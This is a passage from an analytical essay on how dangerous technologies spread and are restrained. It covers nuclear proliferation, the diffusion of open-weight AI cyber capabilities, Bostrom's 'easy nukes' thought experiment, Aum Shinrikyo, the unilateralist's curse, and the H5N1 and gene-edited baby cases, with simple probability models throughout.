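The number of actors who can use a dangerous technology depends on diffusion, its spread from the first developers to others. This number matters because a safety rule is easier to apply to a dozen chemical companies than to thousands of people working from home. Other actors may acquire the technology by buying it, stealing the design or working it out for themselves, which is easier once they know that it can be done. They then have to learn to use it effectively, which can take longer than acquiring it. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916. By 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, but Germany had done more to reorganise its forces around them and defeated France in six weeks.

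The number of capable actors affects which response is most likely. Two or three states can watch each other closely, so they may race, but they may also hold back together. With dozens of firms, one firm's restraint does little to reduce the total danger, so each is more tempted to take the profit while others bear the harm. If a million people have the technology, the danger depends more on the worst users than on typical ones. Suppose each capable actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of a year without a disaster is about 91 per cent with nine actors, 78 per cent with 25, 37 per cent with 100 and close to zero with a thousand.

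### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, once states know about a military innovation, its spread depends mainly on how much money it takes to buy or build and how much an organisation has to change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. An expensive innovation spreads to few states, and the rest look for substitutes, such as an alliance with a state that has it. An innovation that requires deep changes can spread slowly even among rich states, because a successful army or navy has settled habits and senior officers who owe their careers to the old methods. If an innovation is cheap and fits existing habits, many actors should adopt it quickly.

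Aircraft carriers are expensive to build and hard to operate. Besides buying the ship, a navy has to pay to train pilots to land on a moving deck, and crews to fuel, arm and launch dozens of aircraft in a cramped space. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, but Japan and the United States did most to turn carriers into the main weapon of a fleet. The Soviet Union had a huge navy, yet it commissioned its first carrier for conventional fighter jets only about a year before the country collapsed. China bought that carrier's unfinished sister ship in 1998 and commissioned it in 2012. The United States has 11 large carriers today, and no other navy has more than three.

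Horowitz also devotes a chapter to suicide bombing, which costs very little. In October 1983 a truck bomber in Beirut killed 241 American service members. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka adopted the method in 1987, Hamas in 1993 and al-Qaeda later in the decade. But the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA never made it part of their campaigns, although they had explosives and experienced bomb-makers. Horowitz argues that older groups are less flexible and so less likely to adopt a disruptive method.

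Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international relations, object that age is a poor measure of an organisation's flexibility and that size would be better. The choice of measure matters because researchers can easily call a group rigid once they know it did not adopt a method. Groups may also have rejected suicide bombing because their members or supporters found it abhorrent. The theory is easier to test with aircraft carriers, because outsiders can observe the cost and much of the training.

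### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The plants that produced them took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent. The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Britain followed in 1952 and France in 1960.

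On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy about the long and so far unsuccessful negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Kennedy replied that he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (quoted in Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He added that there could be as many as 25 in the 1970s.

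Six countries had nuclear weapons in 1970, including China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel, which has never acknowledged having them but had probably built its first by 1967. India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea built weapons later. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990, so there are nine nuclear states today. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, so he had reason to stress the worst case, and governments that took such warnings seriously may have helped to prevent it. But much of the alarm was also based on how many countries could build a bomb, just as early estimates of Soviet missiles were based on what Soviet factories could produce.

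Far more countries have considered building nuclear weapons than have built them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary of Bleek's study gives 16 launches. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and notes that most were abandoned. He adds that such lists include only cases with public records, so the true number could be higher.

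Bleek's figures also show roughly when countries stopped. Of the 31 that explored the bomb, 14 (45 per cent) never launched a programme. Of the 17 that launched one, 7 (41 per cent) never acquired a deliverable weapon. Countries that had launched a programme were therefore almost as likely to stop short of a weapon as countries exploring the bomb were to stop short of a programme. Not all of them chose to stop. Allied victory ended the German effort, and the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's.

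Fissile material is scarce, which makes the bomb slow and expensive to build and probably explains why no terrorist group has one. Scarcity does not explain why so many states that could build a bomb never built one. By 2012, 31 countries (not the same 31 as Bleek's) had at some point developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs, but only ten of them had built any.

Civilian nuclear technology makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the country more likely to try. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. A later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were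 not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argued that such programmes create political obstacles to proliferation. A country that depends on imported reactors and fuel has more to lose from sanctions, and foreign suppliers may notice a secret project. Both findings can be true, since a country can receive training or a research reactor without having a nuclear power industry.

American alliances gave some countries an alternative to building their own nuclear weapons, which they were capable of doing, and gave the United States a way to pressure them. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. American officials then threatened the wider relationship, and South Korea backed down. But Britain and France built their own weapons despite being American allies, and North Korea continued its programme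 under severe sanctions. Pressure seems to work best on governments that need something from the country applying it.

States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty came into force only in March 1970, so having it in force cannot explain why there were six nuclear powers that year instead of ten. Bunk, a website on American history, describes the treaty in its early years as "more signal than barrier". It had no effective verification, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. Four of those six built nuclear weapons. A low rate of proliferation among members is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because states that want the bomb have the least reason to sign. The treaty became more useful after 1991, when the discovery of how much Iraq had hidden as a member led to stronger inspections.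 Better inspections help in an assurance game, because a state that would rather not build a bomb wants to know that its neighbours are not building one.

Most countries seem never to have wanted nuclear weapons enough to look into them seriously. Bleek found no sign of even an exploratory effort in more than 160 of the United Nations' 193 members. How much a country wants the weapons depends on its circumstances. India had fought a war with China two years before China's first nuclear test, and Pakistan stepped up its efforts after India tested its own device. Sweden had no such rival next door. It had reactors and skilled physicists but gave up its plans in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces did not want a bomb to use up the money for everything else.

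These explanations probably depend on one another. Fissile material takes years to produce in large plants, so other governments had time to notice a programme and offer protection or threaten sanctions. Many of the states they approached were not determined to have a bomb. If the material had been easy to make, alliances and treaties would have had much less time to work and would have had to restrain private groups as well as governments.

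### How fast AI spreads

Once a working copy of a piece of software is public, no scarce ingredient like fissile material limits its spread. An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access, while others publish them, which lets anyone download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. Training a leading model still takes a great deal of money, computing power and skill, but copying one requires none of that investment. Users may also need less of an organisation, because the model can supply some of the expertise they would otherwise have to recruit or train.

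The best open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Several earlier open-weight models were also about two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 (130 days). Developers may have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

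The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

In cybersecurity the lag seems somewhat longer than Raschka's three months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched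 closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, the higher figure in October does not mean that the gap had started to widen again.

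Using AI is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September report for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

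At that rate of 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 to run would cost $1 after about 2.7 years. But Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The last column of the table assumes that the rate slows smoothly over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold.

| Years from now | Cost with a steady 13-fold yearly fall | Cost if the fall starts fast and slows |
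|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $77 | $27 |
| 2 | $5.90 | $2.80 |
| 3 | $0.46 | $0.60 |

The cost reaches $1 at about the same time in both versions, but in the second it falls much further in the first year, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

These are the costs of using a model, not of training one. Their fall lets more people use existing models, but it does not show that more organisations can afford to develop a leading one. Benchmark questions are also simpler than most real jobs, which may need several attempts and a person to check the result. The cost of a finished job could therefore fall more slowly than the benchmark costs measured in Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026).

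Running a capable AI model also takes less powerful hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip catch up with frontier models within a year. A government that can monitor a few large data centres has little chance of monitoring every gaming computer.

### What a lead can buy

A developer that is ahead can help defenders before others catch up. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme named Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About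 five months after the announcement, Anthropic reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that anyone could download it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its account of the timing broadly matches the lags that AISI and Epoch AI measured.

Whether five months is enough depends on how fast defenders can act. Suppose they learn of a flaw five months before attackers can find it. If the number of unprotected machines halves every month, about 3 per cent are still exposed when the lead runs out. If it halves every six months, as it might for hospital equipment or power grids, 56 per cent are still exposed. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* similarly argues that Glasswing gives defenders time for repairs but does not stop similar models from spreading, and that securing critical infrastructure may take years.

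A published fix can help attackers until users receive it, because it reveals where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with Firefox. Mozilla had published fixes but not yet delivered them to users, and the AI model GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws sooner is therefore of limited use unless fixes also reach users sooner.

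Keeping the frontier model from the public also hurts defenders. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic take its most advanced models offline. About two weeks later, SecureWorld's *Alert* reports, the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use one of them, Mythos 5, again. The weights of GLM-5.2 became public that month. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objected that the restriction denied defenders the best tool just as attackers gained a nearly equal one that nobody could monitor. His objection is partly right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused to help. But AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 level with models from before Mythos Preview,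 so the restriction did keep some capability from attackers. It would have been more useful if more defenders had kept their access.

A developer of open-weight models can also stage a release, but only once. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication. The developer of a closed model can later add safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model, but AISI stresses that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently.

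Secrecy works best when an imitator needs many details and much practical skill, but even then the delay may be modest. Spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by only a year or two, and after Hiroshima every government knew such a weapon was possible. If the dangerous idea is simple, secrecy may not last at all. In Bostrom's hypothetical, where a bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery, Szilard could not persuade many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government closed physics departments, clever people would try to guess why, and scientists in other countries would find the answer on their own.

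Export controls can slow imitation if it depends on a physical good that few suppliers make, such as enrichment equipment or fissile material for nuclear weapons, or advanced chips for AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese developers still make the best open-weight model, which is three months behind the best public closed one. This does not prove that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how long the lag would be without them. A shortage of chips can limit how many large models a country trains and how many users it can serve. But once a developer anywhere has published a model's weights, chip controls cannot take back the copies, and they restrict use of those copies less as the models become cheaper to run.

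## Misuse and unilateral action

Restraint by most actors protects people only if the few who do not join in can do limited damage. With some technologies, a single actor can decide the outcome for everyone. That actor may want to cause a catastrophe, or may believe that a harmful step will do good. These cases need different precautions, because evidence and discussion can change the mind of someone who is mistaken but will seldom stop someone who wants to kill, and may even help them do it.

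### Easy nukes

The earlier example of a secret nobody could keep, a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, comes from a longer thought experiment that Bostrom calls "easy nukes". It supposes that physics allows such a bomb but that people and governments are unchanged. The argument rests on six premises.

- Means: someone discovers how to destroy a city with materials that almost anyone can get.
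- Knowledge: the method becomes widely known, whatever governments do to hide it.
- Supply: governments cannot remove the materials. They could ban glass and seize batteries, but broken panes would lie about for years and some people would hide what they had.
- Motive: the apocalyptic residual would use such a bomb, and so would some extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.
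- Policing: the authorities cannot stop nearly everyone who tries.
- Defence: nothing can reduce the damage from an explosion to a bearable level.

If all six hold, hundreds of people each destroy at least one city. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors leave the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for anyone who keeps banned materials. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

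The first premise is false for real nuclear weapons, which need fissile material, but nobody knew this when Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The world was safe from easily made nuclear weapons because of how physics turned out, not because anyone had taken precautions.

A weapon that does more damage per use could be harder to make and still cause devastation. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the world's population, is about 1.2 billion deaths. The table assumes that one person in a million would attack if they could, and includes only direct deaths.

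| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | People who must be able to attack for that many to be expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| 10 million | 120 | 120 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 million |

Bostrom makes the same point by imagining a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they can make a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

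### The chance that somebody attacks

Suppose that each of *N* capable actors does harm with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 10,000 actors and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, the chance of harm is about 63 per cent, even though on average 9,999 out of 10,000 such actors would refrain.

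When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*, the expected number of attackers. The chance of at least one attack is about 10 per cent if that number is 0.1 and 95 per cent if it is 3. Halving the number of people with access therefore helps as much as halving the share of them who are dangerous. The result also depends on the period *p* covers. If 10,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking per year, the chance of ten years without an attack is about 1 in 22,000.

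The formula assumes that attackers decide independently, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody would attack, and a 10 per cent chance that some shared cause, such as a new ideology or a famous attack to imitate, raises *p* to 1 in 1,000 for everyone. The average *p* is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one attack falls from 63 to 10 per cent, but the chance of ten or more rises from about one in nine million to about 5 per cent. Shared causes therefore make a catastrophe less likely if one attack would be enough, and more likely if it would take many. With easy nukes it would take many, and Bostrom expects a shared cause, because the first attack would give everyone the idea.

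The value of *p* is even less certain. It is the chance that a person wants to cause a catastrophe, seriously tries, avoids arrest and succeeds. The few known cases are weak evidence of its size. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts only one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those four decades, the anthrax letters of 2001, which investigators attributed to an American biodefence researcher. If 10,000 people had had similar access throughout the period, one attack would suggest a *p* of about 1 in 400,000 per year. But the true rate could easily be several times higher or far lower, and the letters, some of which told the reader to take penicillin, killed five people rather than millions.

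The share of people with destructive motives also changes. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and objects to treating it as a fixed list of people. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists. But if Ćirković is right, the heavy surveillance that Bostrom considers as a protection could raise *p* while making attackers easier to catch.

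If an attack takes a team, counting dangerous individuals will overstate the risk. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They think it would be much harder for such people to form a group, because the members would usually need to share an ideology that justifies killing everyone. They name three candidates: the belief that this world must end so that a better one can begin, the belief that nature would be better off without people, and an extreme form of the ethical view that reducing suffering matters most. They know of no group that has openly adopted the third.

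A team also has more people who might lose their nerve. If each of five members independently has a 20 per cent chance of quitting or going to the police, the chance that none of them does is about a third.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1984, had the motive, a team, plenty of money and trained scientists. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After it failed to win seats in parliament, Aum sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device to cause earthquakes.

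Most of these efforts failed. Aum tried ten times to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin in a city and failed each time, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, an article about an earlier cult that poisoned food in Oregon.

The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill the judges in a lawsuit against it. The judges survived, but the gas killed eight other people. On 20 March 1995 cult members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, lists 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries. A fourteenth victim died of the after-effects in 2020.

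Aum meant to start an apocalyptic war, but these two attacks killed 22 people. A study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2011), led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, partly explains why Aum fell so far short. The researchers interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. They found that Aum never learned to spread its weapons precisely, Fox News reported. They concluded that biological weapons are probably much harder for terrorists to make than chemical ones. Biology seems to depend more on hands-on skill, which people cannot learn from documents.

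But the researchers also thought persistence was the key to Aum's success with sarin. Danzig compared such groups to a player of Russian roulette, who may find several empty chambers before a loaded one. Ten failures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because if each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, all ten would fail about 35 per cent of the time. Aum's attempts were probably not independent, since the cult may have repeated the same mistakes, so they are even weaker evidence of what a better-informed group could do.

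Aum had time for all these attempts because the police did not stop it. In *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (iNFOnews, 2025), a lawyer for the victims said that the subway attack could have been prevented, but a botched investigation had failed to link the cult to earlier crimes. The police raided Aum's headquarters two days after the attack. A visible success can therefore prompt the police to end a group's campaign. This protects people from a weapon that has to be used many times, but it would come too late to stop a contagious disease from spreading.

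### Rare motives, scarce skill and better defences

Few terrorists seem to want anything like what Aum wanted. Most have a cause and supporters that a global catastrophe would harm. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks. This figure supports the objection that *p* is tiny, but it partly reflects how hard the weapons are to use. Terrorists who prefer guns and bombs because they work might switch if a more destructive weapon became just as reliable. A large enough *N* can also offset a small *p*.

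The shortage of skill is a better reason for confidence about the present. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. The 2003 subway fire in Daegu, South Korea, supports him. One man started it and killed 192 people, about fourteen times as many as died from the Tokyo attack, which a wealthy organisation spent years preparing.

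But the lack of a trend so far would not rule out a sudden jump. Easy nukes would have come from one discovery, and no one could have predicted it from a graph of earlier murders. Kallenborn and Ackerman also argue that advances in biotechnology reduce the education and experience people need to engineer an organism. Students now enter international competitions with work that only experts in advanced laboratories could have done before. Experts disagree about how far this will go. Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the likelihood that terrorists will cause existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term.

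Defence improves too. Vaccines, protective equipment and earlier detection can make an attack less deadly. In the worked example, a defence that stops 99 of every 100 attacks cuts the chance of a successful attack from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the number of capable people then grows a hundredfold, the chance returns to 63 per cent. The order in which these changes happen therefore matters as much as the final balance between attack and defence. Bostrom describes a period of vulnerability that lasts from the discovery of a dangerous method until protection becomes affordable. He doubts that every weapon has a defence, and suggests that there may be none against nuclear explosions.

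All three objections are reasons to think easy nukes are less likely, but they do not show a flaw in the reasoning from the premises. None of them applies to the risk from people who mean well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several actors all want what is best for everyone, and each can take some step alone. If the step is harmful, the actor who takes it will be the one who most overestimates its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the item.

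In their model, the step has a true value that nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead only when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. At least one of five actors goes ahead 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten 82 per cent.

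Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and their estimates are correct on average. More actors would make the average more accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. On average, the most optimistic actor overestimates the value by 1.2 in a group of five and by 1.5 in a group of ten.

The curse is much weaker if the harm is obvious. With a true value of −2, at least one of five actors goes ahead 11 per cent of the time, and with −3 less than 1 per cent. The curse matters most for steps that well-informed people could disagree about. It also depends on the actors' errors being independent. If all the actors relied on the same mistaken report, they would make the same error, and the chance of at least one going ahead would be no higher with ten actors than with one.

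Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a hypothetical country that starts solar geoengineering after nineteen equally capable countries have decided against it.

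### Remedies and vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues propose that an actor in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this.

The actors can share what they know before they decide. This fails if they cannot find one another, if they still disagree afterwards, or if the information itself is dangerous.

An actor can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. It asks what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because its decision makes a difference only in that case. Careful bidders lower their bids for the same reason. If the true values of such steps also follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two actors is for each to go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54. For four actors, the threshold is 1.

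Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, a vote or one chosen person. If no vote is possible, each can hold back unless it believes a majority would approve. The table compares some of these rules for five actors, assuming the same errors as before.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful step (true value −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good step (true value +1) goes ahead |
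|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on their own estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| Anyone may act if their estimate exceeds 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote decides | 3% | 97% |
| The average of all five estimates decides | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | almost 0% | 42% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse. If any one actor can block a step worth taking, the most pessimistic actor decides, and the step fails 58 per cent of the time. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have this weakness, and so does the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interests explain many vetoes, but some may come from honest misjudgement. Giving everyone a veto over a dangerous technology would therefore replace a bias towards action with a bias against it. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe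 a malicious version, in which terrorists with modest means sabotage a measure that protects the world from a larger catastrophe.

A vote does better in the table, but someone has to decide who can vote. If only those able to take the step can vote, the millions it would affect have no say. Such a vote may also favour going ahead, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to take it.

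*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational actors who understand their situation largely escape the curse. The calculation with thresholds supports this. But an actor has to recognise the situation and have some idea how many others are in it, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often correct for the curse accurately.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* questions whether acting alone is bad on the whole. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. They also accept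 that the curse may have done some good in societies that were too deferential to authority. Institutions that already punish dissent probably do not need another norm against acting alone.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, separately altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The teams said their results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that someone would copy the work or the virus would escape from a laboratory.

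In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before. The journals held the papers back, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of work. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

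Opinion shifted in February, when a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and new information, then voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, which gave one government the power to block it. He objected, but applied for the licence and received it. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

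The publication dispute is a poor example of the curse, because nobody published alone. The board had no power to forbid publication, but the scientists and journals waited while others shared information, argued and voted, a process much like the proposed remedies. One problem was deciding who could vote. Flu researchers, who had a professional interest in such work, were prominent at the February meeting, while the public, who would have suffered in a pandemic, had no vote.

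The curse better fits the earlier decision to do the experiments. The two laboratories and their funders made that choice before any wider debate, and others could have made it too. Once two teams had succeeded separately, one team's silence would not have kept the idea secret. A review that begins when a paper reaches a journal can still limit the details published, but it cannot prevent the discovery.

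Nobody can say with confidence whether publication was a mistake. No known attack has used the papers, but that would probably be true even if publishing them had added a small yearly risk of disaster. The benefits are also hard to measure.

### Gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, acted without the agreement of his field. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. But fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the editing gave the girls little benefit and exposed them to unknown risks, which their own children could inherit. A third edited child was born in 2019.

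More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days, and the organisers of an international summit on gene editing, where He presented his work, called it irresponsible. In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. That December a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had practised medicine illegally and forged ethical review documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. He left prison in 2022.

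In some ways the case matches the model closely. Many laboratories had the tools by 2018 and almost all held back, but it took only one to go ahead. If 300 teams could have done it and each had a 1 in 300 chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is again about 63 per cent. In the model, a 1 in 300 chance per team corresponds to a step with a true value of −2.7, which nearly everyone would recognise as harmful.

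But the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, and He Jiankui also stood to gain fame from being first. His secrecy and forged documents suggest he knew others would object. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. Honest overconfidence, ambition and weak oversight could all have contributed, and we cannot tell from this case how much each did.

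No further births of gene-edited children are publicly known. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he planned to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to stop the drug regulator from considering trials that involve implanting edited embryos. He Jiankui's prison sentence, the small medical benefit and the risk of harming a child may also have deterred others.

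Research on embryos has continued. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing single-cell human embryos with a more precise method than the one He Jiankui used. The New York Times (2026) reported that the team started no pregnancies and that Egli called for a public discussion. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the team's paper ends with a caveat about clinical use.

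The geneticist Alexis Komor worries that the latest gene editing of human embryos may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists and could lead to editing for enhancement, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for would-be parents, supported the research. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, argues for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

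Better methods could weaken restraint even if most scientists still oppose using them. If greater precision raises the true value in the example from −2.7 to −2, a pregnancy would still do more harm than good, but each team's chance of going ahead rises from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 44. With 300 teams, at least one will almost certainly go ahead unless laws or the fear of punishment hold them back.

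## Mutual restraint without an agreement

Courts can punish a laboratory that abandons shared restraint, but they can do little to a superpower. Rival superpowers can still punish each other if each holds back only as long as the other does, because one that starts racing will then lose the other's restraint.

### Repeated play

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table repeatedly, with no known last round. Each holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be what one unit of payoff in the next round is worth now. δ is lower if the actors are impatient or if there may be no next round.

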